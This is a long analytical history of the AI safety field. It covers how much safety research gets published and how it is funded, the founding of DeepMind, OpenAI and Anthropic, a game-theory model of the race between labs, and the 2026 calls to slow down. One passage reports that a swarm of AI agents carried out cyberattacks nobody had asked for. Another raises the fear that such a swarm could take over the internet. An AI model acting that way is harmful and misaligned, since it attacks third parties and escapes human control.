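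The share of safety papers at the main conferences depends heavily on what counts as safety. From 2019 to 2026, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 2,328 papers on safety, or 4.2 per cent of all accepted papers. Without the 298 on adversarial robustness and the 657 on interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model, the share falls to 2.5 per cent. Only 43 papers, fewer than one in a thousand, dealt mainly with AI systems that scheme or deceive, or with how to control a system that people cannot trust. Much of this research appears outside conferences, though.

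Counting safety research by its motive gives the smallest totals. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel compiled a database of research motivated by the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They found about 360 items from safety-focused organisations for 2016 to 2020, or about 70 a year, while ETO's count averages 7,500 a year for 2018 to 2023. The later dates and Riedel and Deibel's focus on a few organisations explain part of the gap, but a difference of about a hundredfold must come mostly from how each count defines safety research.

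### Why people wrote the papers

This growth suggests, but does not prove, that researchers came to fear a catastrophe. People choose their topics carefully, because a wasted year can lose them a job, so papers are stronger evidence of interest than the same number of signatures. Some researchers were certainly worried. Amodei and colleagues wrote that their research was likely to be useful against "both short- and long-term" risks, and Christiano was supported by a Future of Life Institute grant for work on AI safety. People who study whether an AI system is scheming presumably also think that such a system might do serious harm.

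Most safety papers have simpler explanations than concern about extinction. A company that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and refuse to help criminals, whether or not its staff worry about extinction. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that commercial incentives increasingly shape what leading AI companies study. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed work, found that much of it dealt with immediate, practical problems in existing systems. The surge in safety papers at the main conferences came after ChatGPT, when researchers had new faults in language models to study.

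The share of safety papers with links to a known safety organisation or funder also fell. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three main conferences had such links. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers for which the full text was available did. Most of the newer work therefore came from people outside the organisations that had promoted the subject. The figures don't show whether these people had become concerned about catastrophe themselves or had found that safety had become a good topic for a paper.

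Guessing an author's motive from a paper is unreliable even for people who know the field. One of the compilers of the database of transformative AI research thought that some papers by Dan Hendrycks barely qualified, because such work would probably happen even if nobody was worried about transformative AI. Hendrycks later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Etzioni, on the other hand, called for safe machines in 1994 and spent much of the 2010s telling the public that superintelligence was no threat.

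## Money and staff for safety work

Budgets are a better guide than papers to how much work people did because they feared a catastrophe. An organisation usually tells its donors what their money is for, but researchers rarely state in a paper why they chose its subject. The budgets strongly support the early safety community's claim that almost nobody worked on the problem. As late as 2014, two institutes did nearly all of this work for $1.75 million. Annual spending has since passed $100 million, but most of the money still comes from a few donors.

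### Farquhar's estimates for 2014 to 2017

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Farquhar (2017) added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He wrote the post for the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and AI Impacts republished it.

| Year | Estimated spending |
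|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.28 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million |

The Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI accounted for almost all of the 2014 figure. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had safety programmes, though most were very small.

Farquhar also estimated the number of technical safety researchers at the main groups at the end of 2016. MIRI had seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. The total was roughly a dozen, not counting academics with grants. The company numbers came from conversations with researchers, and none of the companies had confirmed them.

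Farquhar estimated companies' safety spending by assuming that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. This makes the field's growth look faster than it was, because several important researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. If someone living on a $30,000 grant took a job at OpenAI, the field's estimated spending would rise by $270,000, although the number of people working on the problem would be the same.

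The totals leave out people who worked on near-term policy and anyone who studied verification, transparency or similar subjects for other reasons, so they would exclude most of the tens of thousands of papers that Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory counts as safety research. They also include some activities that are not research, such as outreach and training in rationality. Farquhar thought his data gave a moderately good description of the community of people who believed they were working on AI safety. The early community meant roughly this group when it complained that almost nobody was working on the problem.

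### Comparison with capability money

Investors put about $5 billion into AI startups in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, and the amount had been growing by about 50 per cent a year. Safety spending in 2016 was $6.56 million, equal to 0.13 per cent of the startup investment. At that growth rate, startup investment in 2014 would have been about $2.2 billion, and that year's safety spending of $1.75 million would have been equal to 0.08 per cent of it.

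Investors put about $1,270 into AI startups for every dollar of safety spending in 2014, and about $760 in 2016. Safety spending had grown by two thirds relative to startup investment. But annual safety spending rose by less than $5 million over those two years, while annual startup investment rose by nearly $2.8 billion.

Startup investment is a poor measure of capability research. The $5 billion figure comes from CB Insights, which tracks private firms. It covers any startup with AI as a core part of its products, including one that helped people search a wine database. The largest investment of 2016 was $300 million for Gett, a ride-hailing app. The figure also leaves out what Google, Facebook and Baidu spent on their own laboratories, which did much of the most important research. A startup may also take years to spend what it raises, and may spend some of it on marketing.

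Comparing safety spending with public research money gives a very different ratio. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) budgeted about $195 million in 2016 for the division that covers AI and two related areas. Safety spending was equal to 3.4 per cent of that budget, up from 0.9 per cent in 2014. The percentage changes about 25-fold depending on the yardstick, so its exact value deserves little weight. Still, safety spending was small even compared with the budget of one division of one American agency, and it was growing faster than either yardstick.

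### The first donors

The Singularity Institute, which warned about AGI, had a budget of $541,080 in 2009 and lost $118,803 of it to theft. Its lead donor was the technology investor Peter Thiel, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI, and Thiel became the company's first investor.

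It isn't clear that Thiel agreed with the warnings. Holden Karnofsky, who had heard him speak at the Singularity Summit, thought Thiel wanted faster innovation in general and might be supporting the institute for the sake of the conference.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave MIRI large sums and co-founded both Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), he defended MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, to Karnofsky by quoting Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". So at least one person in a large company laboratory took the institute seriously, but such endorsements were rare enough that Tallinn thought this one worth quoting.

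### Musk's gift and the grants of 2015

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, soon after the Puerto Rico conference. He said he was moved by "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", which was a generous reading of the open letter. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told the Malay Mail (2015) that until then "all the investments have been about making the systems more intelligent".

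The institute invited researchers to apply for a share of the money. Nearly 300 did, and that July it chose 37 projects to receive about $7 million over up to three years (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The winners included Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI; Manuela Veloso, a past president; and Francesca Rossi, president of the organisation behind IJCAI, another large AI conference. Dietterich planned to study how an AI system could behave cautiously when it meets something its designers did not anticipate.

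The applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). That was more than fifty times Farquhar's estimate of the whole field's spending the year before. Many academics were evidently willing to work on safety, or on something they could describe as safety, once funding was available.

Some of the money went to work on subjects other than catastrophic risk, with one project on the economic effects of AI and another on autonomous weapons. Among the early community's own institutions, MIRI received a grant, and the existential risk institutes at Oxford and Cambridge shared £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

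Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million to Musk's money so that the institute could fund more projects. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the programme as the first explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. It also reports that some strong applicants withdrew. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and researchers may have decided that so little money was not worth a long application. Deep learning, the most exciting part of the field, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

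Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reported that the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The programme officer, Daniel Dewey, thought that four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and probably would not have happened without the money. But Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers were describing work they would have done anyway as safety research. Many projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

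The programme may also have helped bring in public money. An NSF official contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed for language similar to the letter's in one of the agency's calls for proposals.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, which became the largest donor to AI safety. Few people investigated as carefully why AI researchers said so little about catastrophic risk, and he ended up reversing his original view.

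In 2010 Karnofsky wrote for GiveWell that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think donors should give to the Singularity Institute. In a 2012 critique, he argued that a superintelligent machine built on the institute's theory of Friendly AI would very probably be disastrous, because nobody could test the theory before the world's safety depended on it. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". A tool reports its conclusions and leaves the user to decide, as Google Maps does when it displays the best route, while an "agent" acts on its conclusions. He saw no reason why a very intelligent machine could not be a tool.

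He also complained of a "lack of impressive endorsements". This mattered to him because, as he later explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he assumed that every important subject has its experts. If the experts on AI did not support the institute, he thought they probably had strong counterarguments that they were not bothering to state. His best guess was that these had to do with tools and agents. In effect, he assumed that researchers had considered the danger and dismissed it.

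He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Yudkowsky had given much the same explanation in 2006.

GiveWell started a formal inquiry in January 2014. Its staff spoke to Russell and Dietterich, and to Tom Mitchell, who had served on the AAAI panel. In GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (June 2014), Karnofsky wrote that he was trying to find out whether researchers had "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or were doing nothing even though action might well help. He guessed the latter. The colleague who wrote the rest of the post was more inclined to defer to the experts, most of whom did not seem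 worried. But he too had noticed that no credible AI researchers had published a rigorous case for their lack of concern.

Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out and found its message very similar to MIRI's, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. Instead, Russell agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky's friends in machine learning told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He did not find the published criticisms convincing. He also saw no AI researcher make an argument like his own about tools, though Oren Etzioni's comparison of AI to a calculator came fairly close.

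What he heard from the Puerto Rico conference persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist, although he did not read the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom. He concluded that no academic field specialised in the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

GiveWell's 2015 overview gives a more debatable interpretation of the letter. If the signatories thought losing control of AI was a problem worth studying, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they had signed without meaning this, people who ought to have examined the question had not, which was also a reason for concern. On this reasoning, the letter supports concern whatever its signatories believed. This is more defensible than it sounds, because Karnofsky and his colleagues had looked for a good case against preparing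 for the risk, and finding one would have counted against concern.

Karnofsky's account is good evidence that many researchers had not engaged with the argument, because he had expected the opposite. It is consistent with what Gates found in interviews in 2022. But Karnofsky relied heavily on friends' impressions, and two of his technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, already cared about safety. He also says little about researchers who had considered the intelligence explosion and rejected it, such as the members of the AAAI panel.

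In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he gave at least a 10 per cent chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. He thought the fields of AI and machine learning gave researchers little incentive to work on the dangers. But his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall. He wanted to fund the work because the stakes were enormous and few other donors were interested.

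### Larger grants and totals since 2016

That August, Open Philanthropy (2016) gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell. It hoped an academic centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and help establish safety as a field. In January 2021 it renewed the grant with a further $11,955,246, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

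In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, a laboratory whose founders said they wanted AGI to benefit everyone, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant was larger than the total Farquhar had counted or forecast for 2014 through 2017. But OpenAI was also trying to build AGI, so the grant shouldn't be counted entirely as safety money.

By March 2019, Open Philanthropy had given more than $110 million to work on AI risk. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* reports that half of it, $55 million, went to a new policy centre at Georgetown University. That centre studies AI and national security broadly. Without the Georgetown and OpenAI grants, the total would have been closer to $25 million.

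Published grants from the main funders of work on advanced AI risk add up to about $111 million for 2024. Open Philanthropy provided $64 million of this, and a fund financed mainly by Tallinn provided another $13 million, so these two sources supplied nearly 70 per cent. Relying on so few donors has been risky. A fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, then closed when FTX went bankrupt that November.

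The $111 million leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. A rough estimate from 2023, based on staff numbers and salaries, put that spending at $32 million a year for four companies, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million.

Spending on AI safety seems to have roughly kept pace with investment in AI, but it has not caught up. Stanford HAI put private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion in 2024. Safety grants and spending on company safety teams together come to about $143 million, or 0.13 per cent of that, the same proportion as in 2016. The match is partly a coincidence, since the 2016 investment figure covered startups worldwide and the estimate for company safety teams is rough.

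Staff numbers have grown more than the early community expected. Stephen McAleese, who has surveyed the field's organisations, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 more on policy and other non-technical work. At the end of 2016, the main groups had about a dozen technical researchers. McAleese's estimate covers many more organisations than the 2016 figure, so comparing the two overstates the increase, but it is still very large.

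Governments began to spend large sums only in 2023. That April, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Security Institute. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with foreign, charitable and company partners. In the United States, the NSF offered $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. Private donors were still trying to expand the field. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving later that year, invited proposals for $40 million of technical research.

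### Whether the money reflects donors or researchers

Much of the growth in funding depended on what a few wealthy people and their advisers believed, so it does not prove that the AI profession had come to accept the danger. Musk's gift paid for most of the 2015 grants. If Farquhar's assumptions about the pace of spending are right, those grants could account for up to two fifths of everything the field spent in 2016. Karnofsky was looking for causes that other people neglected. The profession's lack of interest was one of his reasons for giving, so his grants are not evidence that researchers had become more concerned.

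The money arguably also reflected a change among researchers. Musk gave because leading researchers had signed a letter, and Karnofsky changed his mind partly because Russell spoke up. The presidents of two of the field's main organisations applied for grants in open competition. Companies have since paid for safety researchers themselves, although they also need these researchers to make their products reliable.

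I think most of the money came in because of what the donors believed, and it was so easy to spend because of the researchers' attitudes. Researchers asked for nearly $100 million within months of the first call for proposals, which they would not have done if their profession had found the subject contemptible. But academics apply for many grants, and they could ask for money to make AI "robust and beneficial" without thinking that AI might kill everyone. The applications suggest that a lack of funding had kept many researchers away from safety work, whatever they thought of the risk. The early community was right that almost nobody worked on the problem before 2014, but the applications weaken the inference that researchers stayed away because they did not care.

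## Laboratories founded by people who feared the risk

The early safety community's fourth claim was that capability research raced ahead regardless of the danger. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic led much of that race, and all three had founders who had warned of catastrophe before founding them. This makes it hard to explain the race just by saying that researchers ignored the danger.

### DeepMind

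Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. In its conclusion, which Slate Star Codex quotes, he wrote that such a machine would come close to "absolute power" and that people who prepared carefully might avert disaster. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his research.

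Legg disagreed with the institute about method. On his blog, before he started DeepMind, he described its approach as a bet on a single, centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design, and he thought it was almost certain to fail. He suggested that the institute instead act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising AGI teams and dropping the ones that stalled, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began making serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design safe.

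This plan leaves most of the safety work until a team is close to success, which is also when competitors have the most reason to hurry. Legg had acknowledged that pressure in 2008, when he told Yudkowsky's readers that anyone who did the safety work first would probably lose the race.

Some of DeepMind's early investors worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn invested, as did Peter Thiel, whom the founders met through Yudkowsky. Elon Musk also bought a stake, and said in 2014 that he had done so to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money.

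Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million. As a condition of the sale, the founders required Google to set up an ethics board to investigate the risks of AI. Google never published a list of the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether it had any influence. The founders then negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had failed. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, and they used some of it on safety, but there is little sign that the board ever constrained Google.

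According to TIME, Legg would tell job applicants how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, who became chief operating officer, said these conversations made her worry about her children's future, but she still took the job.

### OpenAI

According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Sam Altman had just taken charge of the startup investor Y Combinator when he called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In December the two men and several co-founders announced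 OpenAI as a nonprofit that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

The emails became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. Both sides chose which ones to release, but the founders had not written them for publication, so they are better evidence of motive than a launch announcement. The emails show how much the founders feared their rivals. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and he opposed giving Musk control of OpenAI because he feared Musk could do the same.

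In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and its founders had started the company because they did not trust the leading AI company. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough.

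Dario Amodei, who had taken part in the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, was working on safety at OpenAI by 2017. The safety team then consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a podcast from that year in which Amodei worried about an arms race between companies and hoped they could be made to cooperate. Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to work on the problem. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how to raise more money and "How do we win?"

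This is one man's recollection of a meeting nine years earlier. If it is accurate, within two years of its launch the company had a concrete proposal for avoiding the race its founders feared, but its president was more interested in winning it.

### Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he thought the size of the risk from AI depended on how carefully developers built it, and that he never saw it as a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, a careful company could reduce the overall risk by existing.

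Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that competitors can adopt them, and it uses its reputation to pressure them. When someone joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in this strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards but also accelerates the field. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly because it did not want to speed up progress. This delayed the race by a few months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and Google's managers declared a "code red". Anthropic released Claude in March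 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed.

### How fear can feed a race

Each of these founders had some reason to think that the world would be safer if their own laboratory led than if a less careful one did. A simple model shows how this belief can make worried people race.

Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to race or hold back, and each cares only about the chance that advanced AI turns out well. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley gave the illustration that a laboratory might see an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it builds the technology quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. Suppose also that the chance is 95 per cent if both hold back, because they have time to solve the problems. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first,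 so the chance is 70 per cent.

| Chance of a good outcome, as one laboratory sees it | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 95% | 60% |
| It races | 80% | 70% |

The laboratory should do whatever its rival does, because racing is worth 70 rather than 60 if the rival races, and holding back is worth 95 rather than 80 if the rival holds back. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 95*p* + 60(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 80*p* + 70(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.4. A laboratory should therefore race if it thinks its rival is less than 40 per cent likely to hold back, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

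Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the more familiar comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. That is true of the laboratories if each is confident enough that it can build superintelligence safely. Another reader of the same post guessed that Amodei puts the chance of disaster below 1 per cent if Anthropic builds superintelligence first. If 99 replaces 80 in the table, racing beats holding back in both columns. Money can have the same effect if a laboratory values being ahead more than the 15 points of safety it loses by racing against a rival that holds back.

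Each of the two laboratories believes it is the safer one, and they cannot both be right. If each has only a 60 per cent chance of producing a good outcome, as its rival believes, a race between them gives a 60 per cent chance when they could have had 95 per cent.

In this model, founders race because they believe both that the danger is real and that their rivals are careless. A founder who thought AI was harmless would have only the ordinary reasons to hurry, such as profit and prestige, and one who thought a rival was equally careful would gain no safety by beating it.

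OpenAI's origins fit this pattern closely, as does Musk's later behaviour. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause and incorporated a new AI company, xAI.

Anthropic fits this pattern less well. Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", and a company could have some of the influence he describes without being in the lead. But he opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is the same reasoning applied to countries instead of companies.

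### Whether the founders made things worse

The founders' main defence is that somebody would have built the technology anyway, and the history of AI partly supports this. Andrew Ng helped start Google Brain in 2011, and Yann LeCun set up Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013. Neither thought fear of superintelligence was a reason to hold back. In 2017, Google researchers, many of them from Google Brain, published the transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots. The race to build advanced AI could therefore have happened without founders who feared the risk, though they may have made it start sooner or run faster.

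Amodei also argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that there was little to gain from going slowly at first. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment risks, in his view, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a serious argument for doing safety research on capable systems, and it resembles Legg's point in 2008 that theorists needed concrete designs to study. But it does not explain why the people most worried about the risk had to build those systems themselves when others were already doing so.

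Members of the early community objected from the beginning. When OpenAI announced in 2015 that it would share its research, Scott Alexander replied that openness would let careless developers catch up with careful ones, who would then have no time for safety. Within weeks Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Yudkowsky objected more broadly, writing in 2021 that the launch had destroyed a budding spirit of cooperation by shifting the question to who would get the technology.

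In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that announces its deep commitment to the climate and promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He recalled that an AI race was the main thing people working on alignment had tried to avoid in the early 2010s. DeepMind had a clear lead then, and they hoped it could go slowly and get things right, but OpenAI ended that hope by giving DeepMind a competitor.

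The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that a company racing both to superintelligence and "to the top" on safety leads others to do both as well. This is a bad trade-off if the best safety practices are still woefully inadequate, as he thinks they are.

The wider safety community was less consistent. Some members took jobs at these laboratories, and Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI. *What just happened?*, an essay on the community's strategy, describes a "lack of criticism of AGI companies until recently" and finds very few discussions of the subject before ChatGPT.

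The critics are probably right that OpenAI shortened the time available, since ChatGPT plainly made Google hurry. It is much harder to say by how much. With only Google and Facebook in front, there would have been fewer competitors, but perhaps also fewer safety researchers inside the leading companies and fewer warnings from the people running them.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building the most advanced models. Amodei was one of these signatories. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day.

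The signatories warned that AI was starting to speed up its own development, and that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the text). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, though it placed the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future".

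Amodei called for a slowdown in September, giving two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to help build the next generation. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

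His first proposal was that each company give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. In the model above, this would raise *p*. A laboratory that can see its rival holding back has less reason to race.

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, but he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

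Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might automate its own development, estimate that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They estimate that the 14-day wait would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. The 60-to-90-day wait would put it off by about two months.

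These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. His group also wants a much stronger measure, a pause in AI research followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. The group believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over Chinese laboratories.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with the gap between competitors, whereas Lifland was estimating when dangerous systems would arrive. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic also gave up less than six weeks of its lead. One LessWrong reader wondered whether it had given up anything, since a company that has just finished pretraining one set of models might turn to the later stages of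 training anyway.

By the end of November, founders of all three laboratories were asking for limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that on 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed humans, under which laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Suleyman, who now runs AI at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation". The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws.

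### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while companies that make many small, specialised models cannot. In September he had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he preferred to leave discipline to product liability. In the table, a laboratory that slows down while its rival races gets the worst outcome, which is why the founders wanted rules that bound everyone.

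The political scientist Dave Karpf attacked the plan from the other direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to business, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public that November, less than two weeks before the second essay (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Karpf also doubted that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth of what the Anthropic staff around them did, they would eventually apply for those jobs. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron, and wanted government enforcement.

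Alexander answered the more cynical version of the charge, that the companies had invented the danger to sell products or shut out competitors. He pointed out that Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before he worked in the industry, and that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. As evidence of those experts' worry, he cited the 2024 AI Impacts survey, whose results had appeared by October 2026. More than half of the 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research, only two points more than in the 2023 survey.

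The AI researcher David Krueger made the same case to Canadian members of parliament. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought they were "desperate" because they were a few years from building something that scared them and wanted someone to step in.

The founders voiced their fears too early to have made them up for commercial reasons. A particular rule could still favour large companies, because a sincere person can propose a rule that happens to suit their employer. Whatever Amodei believes, Sacks's point about fixed costs has to be addressed in the details of the law, for example by exempting small models.

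### What believing in the danger changed

The founders of these laboratories took the danger seriously, so ignorance cannot explain why they raced. Whether they raced "regardless" is less clear, because their fears changed some of what they did. They hired safety researchers earlier than other companies, asked for an ethics board, held back a chatbot for several months and delayed a training run. They also warned the public, which Ng and LeCun did not. But until 2026, their fears did almost nothing to stop them from competing to build the same kind of system as laboratories whose founders were unafraid.

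This casts doubt on the hope, behind much of the early community's writing, that researchers who understood the danger would behave very differently. If Yudkowsky, who had himself meant in 1997 to build AGI, had persuaded many more of them in 2005, the result might have been more safety work and also more laboratories like these. The sample is biased, however, because it leaves out people who feared the risk and therefore decided not to build AGI.

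## Later accounts of why attitudes changed

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' estimates of the danger hardly rose, but many more of them came to want safety research, and a subject that had embarrassed people became ordinary. Participants and scholars have attributed these changes to visible progress in deep learning, respected people who made the subject safe to discuss, donors, a restatement of the problem in machine-learning terms, and the arrival of new researchers. All of these may have contributed, but each can explain only the changes that came after it.

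| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Bostrom begins a book on existential risk |
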